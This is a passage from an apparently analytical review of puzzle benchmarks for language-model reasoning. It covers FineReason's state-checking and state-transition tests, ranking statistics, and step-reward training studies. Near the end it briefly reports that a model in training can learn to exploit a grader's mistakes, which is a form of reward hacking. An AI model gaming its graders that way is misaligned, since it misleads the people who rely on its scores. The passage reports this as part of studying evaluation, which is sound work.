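GPT-4o's checking would be nearly useless. Flash Thinking's would help slightly more than o1's, even though its accuracy on the test was 12 points lower, because it mistook fewer dead ends for solvable positions. But the search would take almost twice as many moves with Flash Thinking, so o1 would be the better checker under a tight output limit. State-checking accuracy gives equal weight to missing a dead end and rejecting a solvable position, though the two mistakes rarely matter equally in a real search.

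These idealized figures assume that a checker's errors are independent, but a model that misreads a position once will probably misread it again.

Yu and colleagues also trained very small models (1 to 16 million parameters) to solve Sudokus and check their own steps. Checking usually helped, as long as the models rarely rejected correct steps. Going back to earlier states helped in Sudoku but not in multiplication, probably because a bad Sudoku grid often breaks a visible rule, while finding an error in a multiplication means redoing the work. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on multiplication problems like those in training, but it did not improve checking overall, since the models rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones.

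### What newer models can do

The FineReason states would probably be much easier for current models. GPT-6 Astra solved most of the very hard Sudokus that Davis and colleagues used, and a model can show that a partly filled grid is solvable by completing it. Solving these puzzles doesn't show whether the model recognizes dead ends equally well.

In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both abilities on complete puzzles. Half of their Game of 24 sets had no solution, as did half of their Hitori grids, in which the solver shades cells to remove repeated numbers. For solvable puzzles the model had to give a correct answer, so it couldn't score by guessing "solvable".

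| Model | Game of 24: solved | Game of 24: impossible sets detected | Hitori: solved | Hitori: impossible grids detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 94% | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 98% | 77.5% | 70% | 86% |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 14% | 50% | 6% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81% | 17% | 34.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-4B after special training | 94.5% | 99% | 63.5% | 94.5% |

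Gemini 3 was excellent at both solving Game of 24 problems and recognizing impossible ones. Qwen3-4B, a small model, solved most of the solvable problems but usually failed to recognize the impossible ones, so a model that can find solutions can't necessarily tell when none exists. Peng and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on a few hundred solvable and unsolvable problems, which largely closed the gap. A high state-checking score may likewise reflect practice at that particular task.

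Detection was much worse outside puzzles. Gemini 3 solved 95% of recent AIME problems but flagged only 21% of versions with a hidden contradiction.

*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on Petri nets, diagrams in which each move takes counters from some places and adds them to others. One kind of question asks whether a given move can ever happen. This resembles state checking, because the answer is yes if any sequence of moves makes that move possible. Another kind asks whether the net can get stuck. This differs from state checking, because a net can get stuck if one sequence leads to a dead end, while a puzzle state is a dead end only if every sequence fails. Yes and no answers are equally common for both kinds of question.

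These questions are part of a benchmark that also includes counting tasks, and random guessing scores about 25% overall. At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.4% on the easy level and 77.8% on the hard level, but at medium effort its hard-level score was only 31.3%. Claude Opus 5's score fell less, from 71.7% at its highest setting to 58.1% at medium. Looking ahead evidently takes a lot of computation, so a state-checking score, like an end-to-end score, means little without the effort setting.

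More computation doesn't remove every kind of checking error. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, had two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, score their own solutions to mathematics, coding and puzzle problems. They measured how often a wrong solution scored at least as high as a correct one. If this happens to a particular pair with probability P, then

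P = P² + P(1 − P).

The first term reflects systematic error, or bias, and the second reflects inconsistency between runs. When the researchers averaged more judgments, the inconsistency kept shrinking, but the bias leveled off. They estimate that with enough computation, bias would account for 91% to 99% of the remaining errors. Even with their best method, the models' chosen answers were right about 14 percentage points less often than the best of their 128 attempts. Repeating a check makes the verdict more consistent, but it doesn't correct a model that systematically mistakes a dead end for a solvable state.

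## State transition: choosing the next move or taking one back

In FineReason's other step test, state transition, Chen and colleagues tell the model whether the current state is solvable and ask for exactly one move. If the state is solvable, the correct answer is a solvable state one move further on that the search has not yet visited. If it is unsolvable, the correct answer is its parent, the state one move earlier.

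Supplying the labels keeps state-checking errors from affecting the score. Without them, a model that misclassified a dead end as solvable would move forward when it should go back, and its answer would not show whether it had misclassified the state or couldn't backtrack.

### One move in the example Sudoku

The paper's sample prompt uses the same Sudoku position as the state-checking prompt. It contains the starting grid, the two previous grids, and the current grid, all labeled "Solvable". It also shows the same dead end, with a 1 in the third cell of row 8. A move either fills one empty cell or clears one filled cell, and the model must write out the whole new grid.

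A 4 in that third cell is certainly correct. The next cell to the right should hold an 8, but it isn't clear whether filling that cell first would also count as correct. In the sample states, each new digit goes into the next empty cell in reading order. If the search tree contains only moves in that order, the 4 leads to the only solvable child, and a grader that followed the tree would reject the 8. The prompt doesn't mention an order, and the paper doesn't explain how such moves were graded.

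Now suppose the current state is the grid with the false 1, and its label is "Unsolvable". The correct answer is the grid without the 1. The prompt includes that grid as the state from one move ago, so the model only has to copy it.

### What the six models scored

The last row of this table is for a program that ignores the puzzle and always returns the previous state.

| Model | Sudoku | Graph coloring | Game of 24 | Grid puzzles |
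|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70.2% | 65.0% | 86.6% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 48.8% | 46.4% | 48.6% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.0% | 45.8% | 54.6% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 49.4% | 23.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 26.6% | 35.4% | 39.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.6% | 20.4% | 14.2% | 11.4% |
| Always return the previous state | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 81.2% |

The program would be right at every unsolvable state and wrong at every solvable one. If all four prompts show the previous state, as the Sudoku prompt does, and the paper's one breakdown of solvable and unsolvable states applies to both step tests, the program would beat Flash Thinking on all four puzzles and o1 on grid puzzles. Chen and colleagues give no baseline for this test.

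They report that most models, with the exception of GPT-3.5, did much better on solvable Sudoku states than on dead ends. They suggest that models are better at moving forward than at backtracking because models generate text in a forward direction. If o1 also did better on solvable states, it failed to backtrack from at least 75 of the 250 Sudoku dead ends, even though the prompt contained the answer each time.

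o1 probably failed to return to the parent because the prompt didn't tell it to, rather than because it couldn't copy 81 digits. The prompt calls for one move "ensuring progress toward a valid solution" and allows the model to clear a cell, but it never states that the model must return to the parent when the label is "Unsolvable". o1 may not have treated going back to an earlier position as progress.

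### The "execution gap"

Most models scored higher on state checking than on state transition. Chen and colleagues call this an "execution gap" and take it as a sign that models skip intermediate steps or look for a shortcut to the answer.

Part of the gap comes from the question format. A random guess is right half the time in state checking, but there are many more options when choosing a move. In the example Sudoku, the rules allow 161 moves: nine digits in each of ten empty cells, plus clearing any of the 71 filled ones. Even if the grader accepted the correct digit in any empty cell, a random move would be right only 6% of the time. From the dead end with the false 1, only one of the 153 possible moves is right.

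A standard correction for guessing is

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance).

This estimates the share of questions a model could answer without guessing, assuming it guessed on the rest. The next table shows state-checking scores corrected this way, with chance at 50%, and state-transition scores as published.

| Model | Sudoku: checking | Sudoku: transition | Coloring: checking | Coloring: transition | Game of 24: checking | Game of 24: transition |
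|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 62% | 70% | 89% | 65% | 95% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38% | 49% | 85% | 46% | 92% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1% | 39% | 14% | 46% | 87% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 39% | 13% | 49% | 65% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3% | 27% | 17% | 35% | 76% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 | −2% | 11% | 4% | 20% | 13% | 14% |

The gap reverses for all six models on Sudoku, and on graph coloring it remains only for the two reasoning models. In the Game of 24, it remains for every model except GPT-3.5, but the transition scores may still be too high. With two numbers left, a player has only six ways to combine them and one move to undo, so GPT-3.5's 14% could come from guessing.

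Any remaining gap doesn't have to mean that the model was bad at choosing moves. Flash Thinking made the right transition in 46.4% of the graph-coloring states, yet it solved 41 of the 51 graph-coloring puzzles end to end. If it had had a 46.4% chance of coloring each vertex correctly, it would have colored a 24-vertex graph without a mistake about once in 100 million attempts. It could have solved the puzzles by repairing its mistakes, but Chen and colleagues conclude from these scores that Flash Thinking is weak at revising errors. The test's rules seem to have penalized something that did little harm when the model solved whole puzzles.

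### Good moves that count as errors

Chen and colleagues sorted the Sudoku mistakes into five types.

| Current state | Error | What the model did | Could it help solve the puzzle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | Multiple moves | Changed more than one cell | Yes, if the new digits are right |
| Solvable | Invalid move | Broke a Sudoku rule | No |
| Solvable | Unsolvable child | Made a legal move into a dead end | No |
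| Dead end | Backtracking failure | Did not return to the parent | Sometimes |
| Dead end | Sibling | Went back and then made a different move | Yes, if the new digit is right |

Backtracking failure, which includes jumping more than one level and returning to the wrong state, was the most common error for every model. Jumping to a sibling was the second most common for o1 and Flash Thinking, while the general-purpose models often broke Sudoku rules.

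A sibling jump in the example would replace the false 1 with a 4. In FineReason this takes two moves, clearing the cell and filling it again, though most people would consider it a single correction. Chen and colleagues attribute sibling jumps to weak instruction following.

Some moves scored as backtracking failures could be sensible too. Suppose a solver writes the false 1 in row 8 and then the correct 8 in the next cell. FineReason's correct answer is to clear the 8, but the puzzle stays unsolvable because the 1 remains. Clearing the 1 instead would make the puzzle solvable again, and it is also a single move under the prompt's rules. FineReason would still count it as a failure because the result is not the parent state.

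Conventional search programs often undo many moves at once. Qin and colleagues print a search record in which a Sudoku solver guesses a 6, fills in 34 more cells by deduction and then finds a cell with no legal digit. It erases all 35 digits together and tries an 8 in place of the 6. In FineReason, erasing those digits would take 35 separate moves.

Davis and colleagues tried replacing their small Sudoku network's usual restarts with returns to an earlier position. Going back to a randomly chosen decision worked better than undoing only the last one, since the network can then make the same decision again. For the better-trained of two versions of the network, no form of backtracking was more accurate than starting over.

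Transition errors also differ in their consequences. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced how Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, moved between lines of reasoning in the Game of 24, logic grid puzzles and planning problems. A program checked whether each line the model abandoned could still have led to a solution. Traces in which the model abandoned a workable line were about as likely to end in a wrong answer as other traces of the same length. The error usually delayed the model, which took a median of 21% of the trace to return to the line. Traces containing a step that earlier results did not permit had nearly three times the odds of a wrong answer.

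These are correlations in one small model, and human reviewers confirmed only 32% of the steps that the method flagged as leaving a line too early or dropping an achievable subgoal. Still, the correlations are a reason not to give an unnecessary retreat the same weight as an illegal move. The study also found that counting phrases such as "alternatively" is a poor way to detect premature switching, because half of the steps flagged this way left a line that could no longer succeed.

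### Losing track of the position

FineReason's strict rules are reasonable because a solver in a long search has to know exactly which moves it has taken back. If it tries to erase five digits but leaves two in place, it will then reason about the wrong position. A model that makes mistakes on single moves might therefore fail in a long search.

Several later studies describe failures of this kind. *AdaC-GRPO* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of Sudokus presented as images, includes one in a trace from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model placed a 9 in one cell and later listed a row with two 9s, but continued anyway. It then wrote, "My step 20 was wrong. Let's go back to step 19." But it never restored the grid from step 19, so old and corrected digits became mixed. After several restarts, it declared every row, column and box correct and returned a grid with two 2s in the sixth column.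 The researchers selected this trace to illustrate a failure. The same model solved about 66% of the 9×9 puzzles in their test, so it did not always lose track.

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compared the small model Qwen3-4B with its thinking version on one Sudoku. The ordinary version filled 12 cells, broke a rule and never backtracked. The thinking version filled 28 before it reached a cell that it had narrowed to 1 or 5. It chose 1, continued, and eventually detected two 1s in the row. When it tried to backtrack, it could not separate the digits it had confirmed from those that depended on the guess.

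The model went wrong before it needed to backtrack. Its guess of 1 visibly broke a rule immediately, because the conflicting 1 was among the puzzle's starting digits. The paper attributes the failure to backtracking, but with a correct list of candidates, the model would have had nothing to undo.

Their Tower of Hanoi example has a similar weakness. According to their account, the thinking version made 89 correct moves out of 127, then spent about 2,400 tokens exploring alternatives and lost track of the disks as a result. But the model's description of the position, written before it explored those alternatives, still had the largest disk on the starting peg. In a correct solution, that disk moves on move 64, so either the model had already lost track or it had not made 89 correct moves.

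Srivastava and colleagues also report that 87.6% of reasoning models' self-correction attempts introduced new errors. The true rate is probably lower, because the sample includes only failed solutions and successful corrections often lead to right answers.

*LongReasonArena* (2025) analyzed the errors of QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba. It found that models can usually check whether a path has already been explored when that is the whole task, but often fail when they have to do it repeatedly in a long trace while updating the position.

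This supports the argument that exact tracking matters, but it also shows a limit of FineReason's test. The prompt includes the recent states, so the model doesn't have to remember them. A model could therefore do well at single transitions and still lose track of the state after a hundred of them. A model could also fail the test by taking two steps at once, even if it tracks the state perfectly.

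A finite-state machine tests tracking more directly. It is a list of rules such as "from cat, on action red, go to desk", so each action has exactly one correct next state and there is nothing to plan. Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, gave models the full list and then a series of actions, and scored each turn in two ways. Turn accuracy measures whether the model applied the rule correctly from the state it was working from, even if that state was wrong. Task accuracy measures whether it had stayed on the correct path since the start. A model that makes one mistake and then follows the rules perfectly can have high turn accuracy and low task accuracy.

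Gemini 2.5 Flash had more trouble with many actions than with many states. On two machines with 80 rules each, its task accuracy after 50 steps was still 100% with 40 states and two actions, but about 50% with two states and 40 actions. Samiei and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble finding the right rule among 40 similar ones. If so, some errors that look like forgetting a position may come from failing to look up the right rule.

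The 50% is also hard to interpret. Under the paper's definition, a model gets credit only if every earlier turn was right, so 50% after 50 steps means about 98.6% accuracy per step. If the score instead compared only the latest state with the true one, 50% would be no better than guessing between two states.

Models' performance collapsed when they had to apply two actions in one turn without writing out any working, but it was much better when they could reason first and record the state between the two actions. The models tested in FineReason could also write out their working, so a small slip in applying a move is not the most likely reason for their low scores.

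### Learning where to return

*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) points out that whether to continue or go back depends only on the current state, because two routes to the same position leave the same moves available. Which earlier state to return to also depends on the route taken. FineReason's labels indicate whether to go back, so at a dead end it tests only the choice of which state to return to.

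*Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) calls a backtrack perfect if it returns to the last correct state before the first mistake. In the example with the false 1 followed by the 8, that is the grid without either digit. Clearing only the 8 would get a low grade because the false 1 would still be there. FineReason would instead grade clearing only the 8 higher than clearing both digits.

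A program also keeps track of positions for the model. The model names the step to return to, and the program restores that position exactly. The researchers trained small models on failed branches as well as correct solutions, so that the models would learn when to abandon a branch and where to resume.

The clearest results came from a maze-like task in which the model could see only the exits from its current location. A model with 600 million parameters solved 76.5% of the mazes after this training, compared with 3.8% after training on correct paths alone. On the hardest set of 4×4 Sudokus, the corresponding figures for a larger model were 66% and 48%. Small models can evidently learn to backtrack, but they learn it poorly from correct paths alone.

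Backtracking to the right point seemed to matter in the mazes. Only 11% of runs with at least one backtrack to a poorly chosen earlier point succeeded. Harder mazes probably produce more bad backtracks, so not all of the difference from 76.5% is due to the backtracks themselves.

A model can backtrack often without solving any problems. On Blocks World, the untrained model backtracked an average of 114 times per problem and solved none. When Beresnev and colleagues tripled the training on failed branches for their main Sudoku models, the backtracks improved, but the models usually solved fewer puzzles.

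## Whether step scores rank models more consistently

Chen and colleagues turned to step scores because the order of two Gemini models changed from one puzzle to another. If inconsistent rankings count against end-to-end accuracy, they should count against step scores too. The table gives each model's average on state checking and state transition, with its rank in parentheses.

| Model | Sudoku | Graph coloring | Game of 24 | Grid puzzles |
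|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 75.6% (1) | 79.8% (1) | 92.0% (1) | 83.2% (1) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 59.0% (2) | 69.5% (2) | 72.3% (3) | 70.2% (2) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.7% (4) | 51.3% (4) | 74.0% (2) | 28.1% (4) |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% (3) | 52.9% (3) | 52.8% (5) | 31.2% (3) |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 39.1% (5) | 47.0% (5) | 63.7% (4) | 25.2% (6) |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.8% (6) | 36.3% (6) | 35.3% (6) | 27.0% (5) |

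o1 comes first on all four puzzles, whereas end to end it led only on grid puzzles. But the reversal behind the original complaint is still there. Flash beats Flash Thinking on the Game of 24, 74.0% to 72.3%, and trails it by 14 to 42 points on the other puzzles. The gap on the Game of 24 is now small enough to be chance, which Flash's lead in finished games was not. Overall, four of the 15 pairs of models change order somewhere in this table, compared with five for end-to-end accuracy.

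### Kendall's W

Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). To calculate it, add up each model's ranks across the puzzles. If the puzzles agree, the best model collects a very low total and the worst a very high one. If they disagree, the totals bunch together. For m puzzles and n models,

W = 12S ÷ (m²(n³ − n)),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total.

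The next table leaves out Sudoku, where five of the six models scored zero end to end. It lists each model's ranks on graph coloring, Game of 24, and grid puzzles, in that order. Tied models each get the average of the places they occupy.

| Model | End-to-end ranks | Total | Step ranks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1, 3, 2 | 6 | 2, 3, 2 | 7 |
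| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3, 1, 3 | 7 | 4, 2, 4 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 4, 5, 5.5 | 14.5 | 3, 5, 3 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6, 4, 4 | 14 | 5, 4, 6 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5, 6, 5.5 | 16.5 | 6, 6, 5 | 17 |

The average total is 10.5, so S is 127 for end-to-end accuracy and 131.5 for step scores. Three identical rankings would give an S of 157.5, so W is 127 ÷ 157.5 = 0.81 for end-to-end accuracy and 131.5 ÷ 157.5 = 0.83 for step scores.

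That difference is negligible. If o1 had colored two more of the 51 graphs, it would have overtaken Flash Thinking on graph coloring, and W for end-to-end accuracy would also be 0.83. Three random rankings have an average W of 0.33, so both measures rank models much more consistently across puzzles than chance would, but neither is clearly more consistent than the other.

Taken separately, the two step tests rank models less consistently than end-to-end accuracy does, with a W of 0.75 each. On graph coloring, for example, GPT-4o was better than Flash Thinking at choosing the next move, 49.4% to 46.4%. Averaging two tests cancels some of the noise in each, an advantage that end-to-end accuracy did not have.

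With Sudoku included, W rises to 0.86 for step scores and falls to 0.56 for end-to-end accuracy, or 0.65 with the usual correction for ties. Step tests had an advantage on these Sudokus because they could separate models that solved none of them. End-to-end accuracy might also have separated those models on easier Sudokus.

W can also be high when rankings disagree about the strongest models. All three end-to-end rankings put o1, Flash Thinking and Flash in the top half, which guarantees a W of at least 0.77 whatever the order within each half. Among those three models, W is 0.11 for end-to-end accuracy and 0.78 for step scores. This is the best support in the rankings for Chen and colleagues, whose complaint was about the strongest models. But it is suggestive at most, because three random rankings of three models would reach a W of 0.78 or more about 19% of the time.

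### Five hundred states from 51 puzzles

Each step test has 500 states per kind of puzzle, compared with 51 finished puzzles, but the larger count adds less precision than it would if the states were independent. They come from only 50 to 98 puzzles, an average of between five and ten states per puzzle. Two states of the same Sudoku share all their starting digits and perhaps many others. A model that misreads a clue in a grid puzzle may get every state of that puzzle wrong.

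A standard formula estimates how many independent observations such a sample is worth:

effective sample size = N ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Here N is the number of states, k is the number of states per puzzle, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two states of the same puzzle. Chen and colleagues do not report ρ. If it were 0.3, the 500 Sudoku states would be equivalent to about 137 independent ones, and the margin of error on a score near 50% would be about 8 points instead of 4. If ρ were 1, the 500 states would be equivalent to only 51 independent ones, one for each puzzle.

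GPT-4o's leads over Flash in the first table are 0.9 points on Sudoku, 1.6 on graph coloring and 3.1 on grid puzzles. Differences that small should not decide a ranking, yet each counts as a full place in W. The grid-puzzle lead also depends on the state-checking test having more dead ends than other states. If that test were scored by balanced accuracy instead of plain accuracy, Flash would lead by about 39% to 35%.

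### Whether the step ranking is right

A measure can rank models consistently and still be wrong. Ranking models by the length of their names would give a W of 1.

Step scores and end-to-end accuracy on the same puzzle mostly agree on how models rank. The rank correlation between them is 0.94 for the Game of 24, 0.83 for graph coloring and 0.67 for grid puzzles, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Arguing that step scores are better requires evidence about the cases where the two disagree.

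Flash solved far more puzzles of every kind than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher step score on three of the four kinds. Outside evidence favors Flash, which scored 35.5% on the 2024 AIME. Jiangjie Chen, Qianyu He and colleagues (2025), in *Enigmata*, list a November 2024 version of GPT-4o at 10.0% on the same competition. AIME also scores final answers, so it is not a neutral test between the two measures, but the result makes GPT-4o's narrow step leads look more like noise than a sign of better reasoning.

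The other case is o1 and Flash Thinking, whose end-to-end scores were close. Chen and colleagues report a gap of 19.7 points between them and write that it doesn't show up on mathematics and coding benchmarks because scores there are near the maximum. The figure matches the gap on the Game of 24, which is the largest of the four gaps; the average is 14.9 points. Nearly all of the average gap comes from state transition, where o1 leads by 26 points on average, compared with 4 in state checking.

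On AIME, however, the two models were almost level and well below the maximum score, with o1 at 74.3% and the January version of Flash Thinking at 73.3%. On GPQA Diamond, they scored 78.0% and 74.2%. The transition test may detect a real weakness in Flash Thinking that those benchmarks miss, or o1 may have been better at guessing unstated rules, such as returning to the parent state at every dead end. Chen and colleagues cite their practical experience with the models, but this cannot settle the question, because a general impression that o1 was better is consistent with a gap of either 4 points or 26.

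A better validation would test whether step scores predict something else, such as how models do on a new kind of puzzle, better than end-to-end scores from the original puzzles do. That test would need more than six models.

### Training on steps

Chen and colleagues' preprint also reports a training experiment. If practice on puzzle steps improves a model's mathematics, the steps presumably exercise something more general than puzzle solving. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two small reasoning models, based on Qwen and DeepSeek-R1, on 2,000 questions. One version of each model was trained only on mathematics. For the other, half of the questions asked for state checks or transitions in Sudoku, graph coloring or the Game of 24.

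| Model size | Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 65.5% | 45.6% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Mathematics only | 73.6% | 51.1% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Half puzzle steps | 76.1% | 53.1% |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 79.7% | 63.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | Mathematics only | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | Half puzzle steps | 87.4% | 71.4% |

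The mixed versions did better on both tests, even though half of their training was unrelated to mathematics. The larger model's gain of 5.1 points on GSM8K is too big to come from the choice of test questions, but its gain of 0.7 points on MATH could easily be chance. The preprint gives one figure for each condition, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

In a further test with 10,000 questions, the smaller model did best on GSM8K when 80% of them were mathematics, so more puzzle data was not always better. With that mix, its score kept rising to 81.3% at about 12,500 questions, while training on mathematics alone stopped helping after about 7,500.

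To save resources, the researchers limited output to 1,024 tokens in both training and testing. Under this cap, a model can raise its score just by writing less. The mathematics-only versions were trained under the same cap and could also gain this way, but training on puzzle steps may have shortened outputs more. Retesting the trained models with a generous cap would show how much of the gain remained.

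The preprint also includes no version trained on whole puzzles with a reward for the finished answer. The experiment therefore does not show that the steps were needed, because the benefit could come from puzzles in general or from more varied training.

Training on puzzles scored only by their final answers can also improve a model's accuracy on other tests, though only slightly. *Enigmata* covers 36 kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku and the Game of 24, and its checkers mark each answer right or wrong. The researchers added 20,000 of these puzzles to the reinforcement learning of Seed1.5-Thinking, a model with 200 billion parameters, and compared it with a version trained for about as long on the same data without the puzzles. Accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.5% on the 2024 AIME, from 74.0% to 75.9% on the 2025 AIME, from 48.0% to 48.4% on a harder mathematics set and from 77.3% to 78.1% on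 GPQA Diamond. The largest gain, 1.9 percentage points on the 2025 AIME, is about half a question on a 30-question exam.

The smaller Qwen2.5-32B showed no such transfer. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of puzzles and mathematics raised its puzzle score from 46.6% to 62.6%, but its AIME score fell from 62.0% to 60.6%.

These gains are smaller than the 5.1 points in FineReason, but the models, tests and output limits differed too much to compare step training with whole-puzzle training. Other recent work doesn't provide this comparison either. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) trained models to solve logic problems with the help of solver programs and report substantial gains, including on logic tasks from outside the training data. Their reward depended partly on whether the model had translated the problem into the right formula, so they didn't test the effect of rewarding answers alone.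 *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports a gain of 3.0 points on the 2025 AIME from automatically evolved puzzles, but it compares them with the original puzzles rather than with no puzzles.

### Rewarding good deductions

Ali and colleagues made the fairest comparison of step and outcome rewards by training four models on logic grid puzzles with each type of reward. The model translates the clues into formal statements, then alternates between explaining a deduction in English and stating it formally. A solver program checks each formal step. A step is valid if it follows from the clues. It is novel if it also adds something not already stated in the earlier steps, the general rules or the clues.

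A correct answer earns at most 0.85 without credit for the deductions. If each part of the step reward runs from 0 to 1, good deductions can add as much as 0.70 when the answer is correct and 0.35 when it is wrong, so a wrong answer can earn at most 0.60. The outcome-only versions got a reward for the answer and for output that the program could parse.

The table gives the share of 700 ZebraLogic test puzzles that each model solved, using the better of two outcome-only versions.

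| Model | Outcome only | Step rewards without novelty | All step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6% | 19.3% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3% | 61.4% | 73.7% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0% | 53.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9% | 69.4% | 77.9% |

Training with all the step rewards together beat outcome-only training for every model, by 6 to 15 points. Each score is an average of three runs, which differed by much less. The method also did better on Knights and Knaves and on problems from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. This is good evidence that step rewards can improve final answers, at least in small models.

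But the results depend heavily on the kind of step reward. Without the reward for novelty, three of the four models did worse than with no step rewards. The smallest model still filled 59.6% of the cells correctly, compared with 59.9% under the full reward, but it completed only 19.3% of the puzzles instead of 54.0%.

The share of a model's deductions that were valid also poorly predicted whether it solved the puzzle. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking after full training, 99% of the checked steps were valid in both solved and failed puzzles. The failed attempts were shorter, with about nine steps instead of 22, which suggests that the model often went wrong by stopping too soon or jumping to an answer. The solver judged these steps against the model's own translation of the clues, so some of the valid steps may also have rested on a mistranslation.

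### Checking steps while the model works

*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) checks steps while the model solves a puzzle, rather than during training. Claude Haiku, a small commercial model, outputs one claim at a time, such as "Alice has the cat." A program rejects the claim if it contradicts those already accepted. Otherwise, it records the claim, crosses the cat off everyone else's list and fills in anything that now has only one possibility. In a second version, the program also points out the undecided item with the fewest remaining options.

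On six grid puzzles, each run three times, the researchers separated the effects of the two kinds of help:

| Help from the program | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Rejecting contradictions | 72% |
| Pointing out what to work on | 100% |
| Both | 100% |

When the program only rejected contradictions, the model rarely made a contradictory claim, but it failed because it stopped making progress. The hints fixed this, and with them the model made no contradictory claims at all. As with Ali and colleagues' novelty reward, helping the model make progress mattered most.

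The size of the improvement is doubtful, though. The sample was tiny, and the program did much of the solving itself. It derived about 60% of the assignments and kept track of the possibilities even when it gave only hints. The 0% for unaided answers is also suspicious. Haiku scored zero on 35 small ZebraLogic puzzles too, both when it answered directly and when it reasoned first. Nine of these puzzles have only eight possible tables and another nine have 16, so random guessing would solve one or two on average. Usmanova and colleagues say that the zeros for a larger model, Claude Sonnet, need rechecking with a corrected program for reading the answers, and a similar fault may have affected Haiku's zeros.

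Hints were not always useful either. On six scheduling puzzles, the model solved five with checking alone and four with hints added. The difference is small, but the researchers noticed that hints sometimes led the model away from a natural order of working.

Outcome rewards can also improve a model's judgment of steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded models only for correctly judging whether a whole solution succeeded, but the models also got better at locating the first wrong step. Their accuracy at this rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average on records of AI agents carrying out tasks, and by more in mathematics. Skill at judging steps and skill at judging outcomes evidently overlap, so a gain in one after training on the other doesn't show which is better to measure.

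### What step labels require

Chen and colleagues labeled each state by searching the whole tree below it. That works for small puzzles, but the trees grow quickly. If a graph needs all eight of its colors, every solution appears 40,320 times in the full tree, once for each way of swapping the color names, unless the program rules out duplicates. A modern solver can often label a state without visiting the whole tree, as Ali and colleagues' method does for single deductions. FineReason's transition test still requires a record of the search, because a correct forward move must lead to a state the search has not yet visited.

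The coded rules also have to be correct. For FineReason's grid puzzles, Chen and colleagues reviewed the code by hand and checked automatically that every known solution satisfied the coded clues. The automatic check catches clues that are too strict but misses those that are too loose, because the true solution still passes. A loose clue can make a dead end look solvable. Counting each puzzle's solutions can also help, since a loose clue may allow a second one. By counting solutions, Usmanova and colleagues found two puzzles in their own collection that had two solutions each.

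Such errors also affect ordinary grading. In *AutoLogi* (2025), a set of logic puzzles for which language models wrote the checking programs, about 3% of the checks gave a wrong result. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the Enigmata checkers for two kinds of puzzle accepted only one stored solution when others were also valid. But a faulty rule distorts step scores more. It can make one result per puzzle wrong in an end-to-end test, while in FineReason it could mislabel all ten or so states from the same grid puzzle.

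Even a perfect solver cannot distinguish a deduction from a lucky guess. In a puzzle with one solution, every correct entry follows from the clues, so a digit the model guessed gets the same label as one it worked out. A checker that tests only for contradictions, like the one in SymStep, also accepts a false claim until something conflicts with it.

Most problems outside puzzles have no executable rules for checking intermediate steps, so researchers usually train another model to grade them. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such graders can be biased or poorly calibrated, and that a model in training can learn to exploit their mistakes. Some failures also have no wrong step to label. For example, an AI agent may fail because it never looked up a fact it needed, even though every step it took was correct.

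## Grading the steps a model writes down

In state checking and state transition, researchers choose the positions and ask the model about them. A tester can also let the model work through a whole puzzle and then grade the steps in its reasoning trace. The checking program in Pencil Puzzle Bench checks only the moves that a model submits, not its trace. Shojaee and colleagues partly graded the traces, using their simulators to check solutions that appeared partway through as well as the final answers.

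The steps a model writes down are appealing to grade because they come from its own attempt, but they may be a poor record of how it arrived at its answer.

### Valid traces and faithful traces

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) argues for grading traces. It defines reasoning as a search in which the solver chooses each step based on the earlier ones and stops on reaching the goal. A final answer gives little evidence of what went right or wrong in that search, and a correct one may come from memory or simple word associations.

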